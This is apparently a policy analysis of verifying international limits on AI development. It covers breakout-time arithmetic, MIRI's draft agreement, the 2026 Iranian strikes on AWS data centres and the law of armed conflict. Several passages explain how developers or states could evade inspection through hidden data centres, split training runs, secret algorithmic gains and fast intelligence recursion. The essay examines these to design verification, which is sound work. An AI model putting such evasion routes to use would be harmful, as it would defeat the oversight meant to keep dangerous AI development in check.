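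Vaynman and Volpe divided 24 weapons technologies into 29 cases and judged that 23 strongly supported their theory, one supported it moderately and five were neutral. The range of cases is impressive, but they scored both the technologies and the outcomes themselves, and only five cases fall in the dead zone. Those five include motor vehicles and biological technology since 1953. States did reach an agreement on biological technology, though without a way to verify it.

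### Where AI belongs

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Military and civilian systems will probably look alike from outside because any sign of their use is hidden in the software, and states will refuse to open that software to inspection because the same technology is used throughout their armed forces and economies. They conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges".

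This forecast goes beyond their data. Their 29 cases are all weapons or weapon platforms. They deliberately left out technologies that only enable or improve other weapons, yet they describe AI as an enabling technology. They also ask whether AI is military or civilian, but a state that fears superintelligence has a different worry, since the project it wants to stop could be run by a private company with no military customers.

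Outsiders would also have trouble telling a destabilizing AI project from tolerated work. In this respect, AI resembles a nuclear plant more than a battleship. The same chips can train a customer-service model or a far more capable system, the methods overlap, and an operator can change what the chips are doing without altering the building.

Some features of AI make it easier to watch than this suggests. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that data centres and their power supplies are visible, and that an agreement could require operators to hand over logs of how they used their chips. Inspectors could compare the logs with a count of the chips. Daley imagines a treaty under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Each would get warning of the other's progress without having to stop its own work.

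These are good reasons to doubt that AI is as hard to monitor as cyber weapons, which can fit on a laptop. But they mostly concern whether a rival can find a facility, not whether it can tell what work is done there. An American official described the same problem with nuclear sites in 1967, writing that governments could often locate them unaided but that "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection".

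States are less likely to accept such inspections when a technology is closely tied to their economies and armed forces, which makes agreement harder to reach for AI than for nuclear power. A large data centre may hold a company's most valuable models, its customers' records and some military work. The chemical industry offers a partial precedent. Its products are used throughout the economy, and its firms pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets, but states still agreed to an intrusive regime. But chemical weapons had only a narrow military role, whereas AI is spreading through armed forces as well as businesses, so inspectors could expose much more.

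A treaty could reduce the problem by covering only the largest training runs, which are rarer than AI in general. That would fit Vaynman and Volpe's finding that states accept intrusive inspections for a narrow set of activities. It would work best if developers kept those runs separate from other work, as the superpowers came to keep missiles separate from space rockets. But the superpowers seem to have done so for military and engineering reasons, and an AI company may have commercial reasons to keep its chips interchangeable.

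Better monitoring technology may not protect states' secrets either. Daley thinks chips could eventually use cryptography to prove how an operator used them without revealing the details of the training. But he warns that as AI improves the analysis of monitoring data, inspectors will be able to infer more secrets from the same records, which gives states a reason to hand over less.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting their use but not their possession. They admit that a state could then respond only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but it is a poor fit for MAIM, whose premise is that a rival must act before superintelligence exists.

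### Four ways to draw the line

Arms control has repeatedly separated permitted from forbidden work by purpose, quantity, place or form of activity, often using several together.

| Line | Example | What outsiders need to establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protective research on germs | What the owner intends, from plans, records and patterns of work | Attackers and defenders may do the same work |
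| Quantity | One tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals | A complete and honest count | Small errors can hide a dangerous amount |
| Place | The single small-scale chemical facility | What happens at the site, and that no secret site exists | A hidden facility defeats the rule |
| Form of activity | The NPT's ban on any nuclear explosive device | Whether the banned activity is happening | The rule also bans harmless versions |

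An AI exemption based on purpose might protect work for hospitals or paying customers. On its own, it would repeat the biological convention's problem, because a developer could describe almost any general-purpose model as a product. The chemical treaty addressed this problem by requiring the types and quantities of chemicals to fit the stated purpose. Inspectors could similarly ask whether a hospital service needs 100,000 advanced chips.

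A limit on training computation looks more objective, but the Canadian worry about processing losses carries over. At the rate used earlier, 100,000 H100s would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. If faults, idle time and poor records left 5 per cent of that capacity unexplained, the gap would be

0.05 × 3.5 × 10^26 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

That is enough for a substantial training run. The 5 per cent figure is an illustration, but some gap is likely in any system this large, and the parties would have to decide in advance how large a gap they could accept.

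Confining the largest training runs to named data centres would let inspectors concentrate on a few places. Any large run elsewhere would be a violation, whatever its purpose, so rivals would have less to argue about once they found one. They would still need a way to search for undeclared sites, and that search would be harder the more a developer could split a run among smaller data centres.

A rule based on the form of an activity might ban fully autonomous AI research even when the developer only wanted new medicines. It would close the loophole that India used, and would also block some harmless research. But a nuclear explosion is a distinct event that instruments can often detect from far away, while the gradual automation of research that Abecassis expects would give outsiders no such signal.

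Governments have sometimes banned only the work they could detect. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The treaty the two governments signed later that year did not cover underground tests, and both went on testing underground for decades.

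## Civilian AI services and the data centres that run them

A promise to leave civilian AI alone is hard to apply to data centres, because their owners may use the same building to serve customers during the day and train a new model at night. Few governments would call a customer-service chatbot a threat, but a rival has to decide how to treat the building it runs in, and "civilian" describes only who uses the AI.

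### Five uses of one data centre

A company with 100,000 AI chips at one site is furthest from running a frontier project when it uses them to answer users, because the chips are only running a finished model. Outsiders can see signs of this use, since traffic rises and falls with customers' waking hours and an intelligence agency can buy a subscription and try the service. But neither sign proves that the whole site is serving users.

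Adapting a model for a customer, for example by training it further on a law firm's documents, changes the model itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that, with 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference (running a model to answer users) does. An inspector who could measure the site's internal network could therefore usually distinguish a large adaptation job from inference. Satellite images would not show the difference, and even the inspector might miss a small job that ran on a few chips.

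Generating training data is closer to a frontier project, because a developer can have a model write and check millions of solved problems, then train its successor on them. But the chips are only running a finished model, so this work is harder to distinguish from answering users than adapting a model is. An inspector who saw traffic between the chips fall might even conclude that the site had become less of a concern. The best clue is that the output stays inside the company, but that clue fails if the company also trains on its customers' conversations.

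In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Many of the chips may be producing attempts at any moment, much as they would when generating data, but the developer keeps updating the model and sending the new version back to those chips. Inspectors with network measurements or logs could look for this pattern, but someone outside the building would have little chance of seeing it. Developers also use reinforcement learning to adapt models for customers, so finding this pattern would not show that the company was building a more capable general model.

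A rival would probably worry most about AI agents doing the developer's own research, since that could lead to intelligence recursion. But an agent repairing a bank's software uses the chips in much the same way as one improving the developer's training code. The research agent might launch training experiments that inspectors could notice. If it didn't, inspectors would have to read the agents' instructions and output to tell the two apart, and these are among the developer's most valuable secrets.

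Network measurements can separate much training from inference, but answering users and automating research are both mostly inference, even though they sit at opposite ends of the range from tolerated to destabilizing work. Scher and colleagues concede that it is much easier to check whether a developer is creating a new model than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous research. Many AI companies already monitor how people use their models, for instance to catch attempts to make biological weapons, but nobody outside the companies knows how thorough this monitoring is. Deployment and development also overlap in ordinary business. By 2025, some large technology companies claimed that AI was writing a substantial fraction of their code.

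### What MIRI's draft agreement would leave in use

In November 2025, MIRI published a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, written for the institute, that mainly distinguishes running existing models from making new ones. People could keep using their current chatbots, but developers would face strict limits on training.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Running existing models | Allowed, subject to the rule on chips below |
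| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of models older than the agreement | Ban above 10^23 FLOP |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is low compared with the training of recent models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the ceiling by mid-2025. Developers have released many of these for anyone to download, so no agreement could stop people from running them. The lower limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from improving them much.

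The limit on chips would barely affect hobbyists. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and they would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A commercial data centre works on a different scale. If the company with 100,000 chips set aside 1 per cent of them, running at 40 per cent of peak, they would perform

1,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 = 4 × 10^17 operations a second

and would pass 10^23 FLOP in about three days and 10^24 in about 29. An inspector who could account for 99 per cent of the site's work would still not have ruled out a forbidden run.

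The draft's remedy is to restrict the hardware as well as monitor it. Connecting chips with slow cables can prevent them from training large models while still letting them run models. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they still could not be sure what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Even ordinary services would therefore be safe only while the verification worked.

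Slow cables would do little to limit data generation or research agents. Scher and colleagues could accept this because they judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to advance superintelligence much just by running. Anyone adopting their draft would have to make that judgement again for every model released since. Scher and colleagues also say that once a model can automate much of AI research, controls must extend to inference and become more invasive.

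Better methods would also weaken the training limits, so the draft restricts some research too. It cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that once took 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP to reach would take 10^24 three years later. The agreement's technical body could, however, grant exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above the ceiling.

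MAIM would leave far more civilian development alone than MIRI's draft would. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to keep strengthening their economies and armed forces with AI. A company could train a new commercial model with 100 times the computation that MIRI's draft permits, and rivals might not object, but the company would have no numerical threshold for judging when they would.

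Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, also argue that a large collection of capable AI agents could rival a skilled workforce, so a nation's stock of advanced chips may define its economic power. If they are right, a rival might come to fear civilian deployment even with no frontier project behind it. The rival would then find it hard to keep a promise to spare civilian services, because keeping it could mean accepting economic decline.

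### Whether to exempt commercial frontier developers

Some frontier developers are companies with many paying customers, and there is a reasonable case for leaving them alone. Sparing them would give their government more to lose by defying the threat. Commercial projects are also easier to watch than secret government ones, because a company that sells its models lets rivals test them. If the threat drove frontier work from companies into military laboratories, rivals would know less about it.

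Companies are also the most likely builders of superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues say that powerful corporations are already financing several projects to build it, and Scher and colleagues expect a private company to get there first, perhaps in partnership with a government. An exemption for commercial developers would therefore protect the projects that deterrence is supposed to stop. Public testing is only a partial safeguard, because a company may have a stronger model in its laboratory than the one it sells.

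This objection seems decisive against exempting whole companies, but not against exempting their services. A developer could serve its customers from data centres where inspectors had found that the chips could not train large models, and do its training at other sites that rivals had not promised to spare. Revenue from the service would still pay for the training, and users' conversations might still be used as training data, so rivals would still see the two as connected. But disabling the service would not directly stop a training run elsewhere, so rivals would lose much of their reason to attack the service. The value of the arrangement depends on how long the developer would need to undo it.

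### The strikes on Amazon's data centres in 2026

Data centres that serve the public have already come under military attack. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Israel and several Gulf states. On 1 March, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. In AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), Amazon described structural damage, power loss and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting. According to Moffet and Travers's *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026), this is believed to be the first direct military attack on one of the giant American cloud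 companies.

Amazon divides each cloud region into at least three zones, physically separate groups of data centres, so that the others can take over if one fails. Iranian drone strikes knocked out two of the UAE's three zones. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* lists disruptions at several large banks, two payment firms and a ride-hailing and delivery company. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, which took Amazon's whole Bahrain region offline.

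Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reported in September that Amazon could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one zone in the UAE. Amazon said the damage in Bahrain had exceeded what its services were designed to withstand. According to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026), most customers had moved their work elsewhere in time, but data stored only in those places is permanently lost.

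Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the data centres to identify their role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities. Whether the centres had any such role is still unclear. The Intercept (2026) could not establish whether the sites had military users, and an American Air Force contractor told reporters that classified government work stays in facilities inside the United States, though some contractors' data might have been affected. In July the Guards claimed to have destroyed an Amazon data centre in Bahrain. Neither Amazon nor Bahrain had commented when NDTV's *Iran Claims It Attacked Amazon Data Centre In Bahrain* reported the claim.

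None of Iran's stated reasons concerned a frontier project, so the strikes are weak evidence about how MAIM would work. They do show that a state at war may attack commercial computing on suspicion alone, and that backup systems designed for accidents may not survive such an attack.

### Data centres in the law of armed conflict

Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacks and reprisals against civilian objects, which are all objects that are not military objectives (*Appendix 5*, 2022). To be a military objective, an object must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but according to Just Security, customary law binds them to essentially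 the same targeting rules.

A data centre with both military and civilian users has less legal protection than its civilian customers might expect. If an army runs its targeting software on some of the servers, the prevailing view is that the whole building becomes a military objective. The attacker must still avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage, but states disagree about which harm counts. The United States and Israel treat an indivisible building as wholly military, so they would not count damage to the civilian servers inside, while the ICRC would. The ICRC would also expect the attacker to use a narrower method where feasible, such as a cyber operation against the military data alone. Lawyers have not settled whether the loss of civilian data counts as damage, so the permanent data losses in Bahrain might weigh heavily in that comparison or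 not at all.

An attacker must also know enough about a target before striking it, and the prevailing view is that it must treat the object as civilian in cases of doubt. If Iran attacked the data centres to find out what they were for, it should have found out first. The July claim also raises the question of reprisals. AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain* reports that the Guards described the attack as a response to American airstrikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant. Article 52 forbids reprisals against civilian objects, though it is less settled whether that ban binds states outside the protocol. The Guards also said the building served American intelligence. If it did, it may have been a military objective anyway.

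This presumption is far stricter than the calculation that might drive a deterrence regime, under which a fearful government could attack a project it thought 95 per cent likely to be harmless. MIRI's draft reverses the presumption for work beyond its limits, assuming that anyone who trains AI beyond them without authorization is trying to build superintelligence.

The data centres that the law protects also differ from those that an exemption would cover. Just Security stresses that a site is a lawful target only if it makes a real contribution to military action and the advantage of attacking it is more than speculative. By that reasoning, a strike on a purely commercial frontier project would probably be unlawful, however dangerous a rival thought the project was, unless armed forces were using the site or were going to use it. Yet a data centre that only answers users' queries could become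 a lawful target in wartime if one of those users is an army.

An exemption could narrow this gap by requiring operators to keep military work out of the data centres it covers. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, argues that data centres should not be lawful targets, but that governments and companies must take precautions to keep them from becoming so. The United States already requires its cloud contractors to store military data inside the country or on its own bases unless an official authorizes otherwise. Iran attacked the Gulf sites anyway, so such a rule protects civilian customers only if the other side knows about it and believes that operators follow it.

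### Other states' claims to civilian AI

The people who lost banking and delivery services in March lived in countries that were not part of any US-China contest over superintelligence. Many governments want AI services for their citizens, and some also want to host the data centres. The UAE spent years persuading Washington to sell it the best AI chips, and in May 2025 it announced plans for a complex that would draw 5 gigawatts of power, according to MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026).

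Reuters reported that after the strikes, the UAE began to consider dispersing a major AI data-centre project and using underground and blast-resistant construction. These are sensible defences against drones, but they would make the data centres harder to monitor and disable, and MAIM's proponents want large AI projects to stay exposed. A government that has just seen strikes set commercial data centres on fire is unlikely to leave its own exposed unless it has good reason to believe that rivals will not attack them.

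Under MIRI's draft, such governments could own and make AI chips if they joined and accepted monitoring. If they stayed out, they could not buy chips but could still rent computing power from members, unless the coalition stopped that too. The nuclear treaty recognises peaceful nuclear energy as a right, whereas access to computing power would depend on terms that the United States and China had the largest say in setting. Scher and colleagues see this conditional access as an incentive to join, but a government with no frontier project could fairly see it as two foreign powers deciding how much AI its hospitals may have.

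The practical loss might be smaller than the political one. Suppose a country wants a model that works well in its own language. Training takes roughly six operations per adjustable number in the model for each fragment of text, so adapting an existing model with 70 billion such numbers up to the 10^23 limit would allow

10^23 ÷ (6 × 7 × 10^10) ≈ 2.4 × 10^11 fragments

or about 240 billion, which is far more text than most languages have online. What the country could not do is build a comparable model from nothing, so it would depend on one that foreigners had made.

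Hendrycks and colleagues would deny AI chips to terrorists and "small pariah states" but leave most other countries free to buy them. That is more generous to a country like the UAE than MIRI's draft is. But a state that the suppliers consider a pariah would gain nothing from an exemption for civilian data centres and would have little reason to respect one. It could also attack those data centres without advanced AI, as Iran did when it used drones to put two of Amazon's three cloud zones in the UAE out of action.

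## Breakout time from civilian infrastructure to a frontier project

Breakout time is how long a state would need to go from permitted activity to a completed forbidden result once it decided to do so. It matters to a rival even when an inspector correctly finds that a data centre only serves customers, because the owner could later use it for something else. A rival can leave civilian data centres alone and react to any change if breakout would take a year, but it may feel it has to act on suspicion if breakout would take a week.

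### How nuclear inspectors measure it

Nuclear inspectors begin with an amount of material. The IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency), which applies nuclear safeguards around the world, defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency then estimates how long a state would need to turn different materials into the metal parts of a bomb:

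- 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal
- 1 to 3 weeks for oxides and other compounds of the same materials
- 1 to 3 months if the material is still inside used reactor fuel
- 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel of power stations

These estimates are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that the state already has the factories it needs, has tested its methods and has built the rest of the bomb.

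The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary set goals for how quickly inspectors should detect a sudden diversion: one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for used fuel and one year for low-enriched uranium. The agency wanted these times to roughly match how long a state would need to turn each material into weapon parts, but plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form would take only 7 to 10 days. A well-prepared state could therefore finish the parts before inspectors noticed that anything was missing.

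The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran made the term "breakout time" widely known. It meant the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, which was two to three months before the deal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program*. The negotiators wanted at least a year, and the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* explains that they got it by limiting Iran to 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and 5,060 working centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran had previously been enriching uranium with about 10,200 of its more than 19,000 installed centrifuges, according to the Arms Control Association's *Section 3*. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* inferred that a year was long enough for other governments to respond because the United States seemed comfortable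 with it. Nobody had calculated that they would need exactly a year.

Iran's one-year breakout time shrank after the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran began to exceed its limits in July 2019. An American official put it at as little as one week in March 2022, and the Defense Intelligence Agency put it at "probably less than one week" in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Going back to the old limits would not have restored the full year, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. AI developers who have found better ways to train models will likewise keep that knowledge even if they give up some of their chips.

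Breakout time also covered only the time needed to produce the uranium. American intelligence agencies thought the other steps towards a weapon would take about another year, though Iran could work on them while producing the uranium. The measure assumed that Iran would use its declared sites, but the US government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones.

In June 2025, American and Israeli aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear facilities, even though a public American intelligence assessment that year had stated that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Breakout time was not the only reason for the attack, but Iran could have broken out within a week, and the assessment did little to protect it.

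### The arithmetic for AI

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a rough equivalent of the significant quantity in nuclear safeguards. Its compute threshold is the amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible, so inspectors have to account for everything beyond it. The comparison is loose because the physics of a bomb does not change from year to year, while the amount of training needed to produce a dangerous AI system is unknown and falls as methods improve.

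With that caution, a simple formula gives the breakout time:

breakout time = conversion time + required FLOP ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × algorithmic gain)

Conversion time covers whatever the developer must do before training starts, such as moving customers elsewhere, rewiring the network and preparing data. Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Algorithmic gain measures how much more efficient the developer's methods are than those assumed in the estimate of required FLOP, so a gain of 3 means the same result takes a third of the computation.

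Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, put the largest training runs at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP as of September 2025. For 100,000 H100-equivalents, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 per cent utilization, the training takes

5 × 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds

or about 145 days. Other combinations give very different answers, even before adding any conversion time:

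| H100-equivalents | No algorithmic gain | Threefold gain | Ninefold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,447 days | 482 days | 161 days |
| 100,000 | 145 days | 48 days | 16 days |
| 1,000,000 | 14 days | 5 days | 2 days |

The middle row is plausible. Scher and colleagues write that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that many are public knowledge. The total number of chips in a country is harder to establish because no public register lists them all. MIRI's draft agreement would give governments 120 days to compile one. If a rival's estimate of the total is wrong by a factor of two, its estimate of the training time will be wrong by the same factor.

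At the other extreme, 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft would allow outside monitored sites, would need about 2,000 years at 50 per cent utilization, so a state would gain almost nothing by threatening their owners.

The figure for operations per second is also uncertain. An H100 runs about twice as fast if the developer uses less precise numbers, as Scher and colleagues assume in their own calculations, and this would cut the time from 145 days to about 72. The estimate of required FLOP, however, could be too low, because a frontier project aims to surpass every existing system and may need far more than the largest run of 2025. If it needed ten times as much, 100,000 chips would take about four years unless methods improved.

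MIRI's draft relies on the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress, a threefold improvement each year, which comes from Ho and colleagues (2024). At that rate, a developer moves one column to the right in the table every year without buying more chips. But progress is uneven, and the same researchers credited the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with a 7.2-fold efficiency gain, or nearly two years of progress at once.

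To keep the protection that a limit of 16 H100s gives today, governments would therefore have to lower it to about five next year and to less than one after three years. Scher and colleagues worry that ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter.

### What the formula leaves out

A developer that already serves an advanced model to customers from its data centre doesn't have to train a new one from scratch. Suppose it could reach the forbidden result by training its existing model further, with a tenth of the computation. The 100,000 chips would then need about 14 days instead of 145. Nobody knows whether a tenth is the right fraction. Iran's enriched uranium provides a similar head start. The IAEA estimates that Iran has 440.9 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which worries other governments because most of the work needed to reach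 weapons grade is already done.

Reinforcement learning makes FLOP counts less informative, because a modest amount of it can improve a valuable skill, such as programming, more than the count would suggest. Scher and colleagues also see early signs that developers can get better results by letting a finished model compute longer before it answers. A rival that watched only for large training runs could miss both kinds of improvement.

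Monitoring could also miss better algorithms. If a developer's researchers secretly find a way to do the same training with a third of the computation, the breakout time for 100,000 chips falls from 145 days to 48, and the site looks the same in satellite photographs. Scher and colleagues expect that steady progress would give plenty of warning that an agreement was becoming unstable, but that a major innovation might give very little.

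AI systems that do research could shorten the time further by speeding up algorithmic progress during the project. If methods improve at the usual threefold rate per year, the 145 days become about 120. If AI systems made progress ten times as fast, a figure chosen only for illustration, the project would take about 56 days. Both estimates generously assume that the developer can apply every improvement as soon as it appears, whereas a real developer would often have to restart training to benefit from a new method.

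Other omitted factors would lengthen the time. Large training runs fail and have to resume from an earlier point, and developers usually need many smaller experiments before they commit their chips to a big one. A finished model would also still have to be turned into a weapon, as enriched uranium has to be made into a bomb. Mazarr points out that new discoveries need testing and manufacture, which suggests that a government afraid of superweapons would have some time left after training ended, though one afraid of losing control of the system itself could not count on that.

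Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find secret data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about those with 1,000. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need about four years for the run in the table, or only 161 days with a ninefold efficiency gain. Developers may also be able to spread training over many sites, so a rival cannot judge the danger from the largest site alone.

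### How much warning an exemption needs

A rival can safely promise to spare civilian data centres only if it could still stop a breakout after it began:

time to detect + time to attribute + time to decide + time to respond < breakout time

Attribution means establishing that a violation has occurred and who is responsible. A drop in customer traffic could come from a forbidden training run, a software fault or a public holiday. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists ambiguous findings, attribution, enforcement and increasingly efficient computing among the main challenges for verification, though it describes them as possibly manageable.

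In an illustrative case, inspectors visit every 30 days, attribution takes 14 days, the political decision takes another 14, and an effective response takes 30. If a breakout starts just after an inspection, these steps take 88 days in total. This is well under the 145 days needed for a breakout at a site with 100,000 chips, so an exemption for such a site would be usable. A threefold algorithmic gain would make it unusable by shortening the breakout to 48 days. Attribution, the decision and the response alone take 58 days, so the response would be too late even if an inspector noticed the violation on the first day.

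Inspectors will not notice everything, either. In the 145-day case, the rival has to start attribution by day 87, which leaves time for only two inspections. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA gave 90 per cent as its "high" detection probability for nuclear accounting and 20 per cent as its "low" one. If the same figures applied independently to each visit, the two inspections would catch the breakout 99 per cent of the time in the high case, but only 36 per cent in the low one:

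1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36

A state that wanted to cheat would look for the low case. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly argues that a whole verification system is roughly as likely to catch a violation as its weakest check, because a rational violator will choose that one. Excellent inspections of declared data centres would therefore do little to protect an exemption if the search for undeclared ones was poor.

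Inspecting more often saves time at the cost of more false alarms. The IAEA usually sets its statistical tests so that no more than 5 per cent report missing material when nothing has gone astray. If inspectors made one such test a month at 50 data centres, they could still expect about 30 false alarms a year:

50 × 12 × 0.05 = 30

A government with a year to respond could investigate each alarm. If it had only two weeks, it would have to choose between ignoring some alarms and attacking in response to others, and honest operators would bear part of the risk.

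The monitoring required also depends on how closely matched the rivals are. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreed pause between a leading AI power and a follower. In its main example, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it broke the agreement. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. In the model, the monitoring needed is inversely proportional to this time, so the better-equipped follower requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The time shrinks as computing power grows, and in every variation where an agreement was possible at the start, it was shorter two years later.

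In the same model, better monitoring can compensate for some of this. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could begin with a catch-up time of only 3.45 months, making it possible even between the two equally equipped rivals. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but they make it hard to defend an exemption that keeps the same inspections while the data centres grow.

### How fast would recursion be?

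In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis thinks other states may have far too little time to respond. He describes an "extremely short 'breakout' distance" between acceptable uses of AI, such as writing software autonomously, and a decisive advantage, such as a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. He concludes that other states would need better monitoring and faster responses than seem practically attainable.

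Hendrycks and Khoja take him to mean that intelligence recursion could happen in days or weeks, though his essay gives no figure. They argue that most projections put it at months or years, which would leave plenty of time to disrupt it.

Part of the disagreement is about when to start counting breakout time. Hendrycks and Khoja start when recursion begins, whereas Abecassis starts from a permitted use that may look almost the same as recursion. If AI systems take over research gradually, a rival could spend much of the available time working out whether recursion had started.

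Abecassis may be closer to Hendrycks and Khoja on speed than he appears. He also co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement, published seven months after his essay. The agreement suggests that automated research might produce substantially superhuman AI "in months or a few years", nearly the same range that Hendrycks and Khoja give.

But the forecast range is too wide to show whether an exemption would work. In the example above, the rival needed up to 88 days. The forecast allows for a recursion that takes two years, which would leave a large margin, or three months, which would leave almost none. Since nobody has observed a full recursion, a cautious government would plan for the short end of the range, at least for data centres where AI agents could do research.

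If recursion proves too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, Hendrycks and Khoja would use earlier ones. This would give the threatening state more time but leave developers with fewer protected activities. For example, a service that runs thousands of programming agents might be protected under a red line at recursion but not under an earlier one.

### Ways to lengthen breakout

The most direct way to lengthen breakout time is to limit how many chips an exempt site may have. If a company divided 100,000 chips among ten sites and could not use the sites together, each site would need about four years for the training run that all the chips together could finish in 145 days. Customers would notice little, since most requests need only a small share of the chips, but the company would have to pay for ten buildings and inspectors would have to visit ten places. Dividing the chips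 also conflicts with MIRI's plan to gather them into fewer sites, where governments could more easily monitor them and, if necessary, disable them. Limiting the total number of chips would avoid this conflict. MIRI's draft would let its governing council cap yearly production of AI chips at a level that allows for replacements and modest expansion. Civilian AI services would become scarcer and more expensive as a result.

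Slower connections between chips are more promising for ordinary inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a group of chips with limited connections to the rest of the site cannot feasibly take part in a larger training run, however incomplete the operator's records are. To break out, the owner would have to rewire the site, and inspectors might see the work. If rewiring took 60 days, the 48-day breakout would become

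60 + 48 = 108 days

which is longer than the 88 days the rival needs in the example. But a hospital or law firm that wanted to train a large model on its own records might have to use another site, without the same protection.

Engineers might eventually build chips that can run models but not train them, perhaps by restricting their speed, memory or numerical precision. A developer would then need different chips to train anything large, which could add months or years to its breakout time. The restricted chips would have to resist tampering by governments, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for developing suitable protections. Making new chips with these protections might take another four years, though Scher and colleagues hope that engineers could modify existing chips in one or two. The restricted chips could still run AI systems that do AI research, and their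 owners could no longer switch them from serving customers to adapting models when demand changed.

Governments could also try to control a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by requiring an outside custodian to approve every transfer to a site capable of training. In the earlier example, a developer without access to its existing model would need 145 days instead of 14. But copying a file leaves the original in place, so the custodian could not detect an unapproved copy the way a nuclear inspector detects diversion, by finding that material is missing. Custody would also make it difficult for customers to run models on their own machines, and it could not recover models that developers have already released for anyone to download.

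Eliminating AI chips is the surest way to lengthen breakout time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled existing AI chips and the industry that makes them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed to develop superintelligence. They decided against this option because they think inspectors can track chips well enough that the extra time is not clearly worth shutting down every service that runs on them.

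## Whether alignment and safety research should be protected

Rivals might tolerate a civilian AI service because it does them little harm. They have more reason to tolerate safety research, since its results might protect them too. But much of this research happens at the companies that build frontier models, often on the same chips, and some of its results have made AI more useful and powerful.

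### What counts as safety research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a system aligned, roughly, if it acts as its users or designers intend. An aligned system can still be dangerous to other states, because its designers may intend to use it against them.

The label "AI safety" often covers other kinds of work too. Evaluation tests what a model can do and how it behaves, for instance whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. Interpretability research examines the numbers inside a model to work out how it produces its answers. Security work keeps outsiders from stealing a model or tampering with it.

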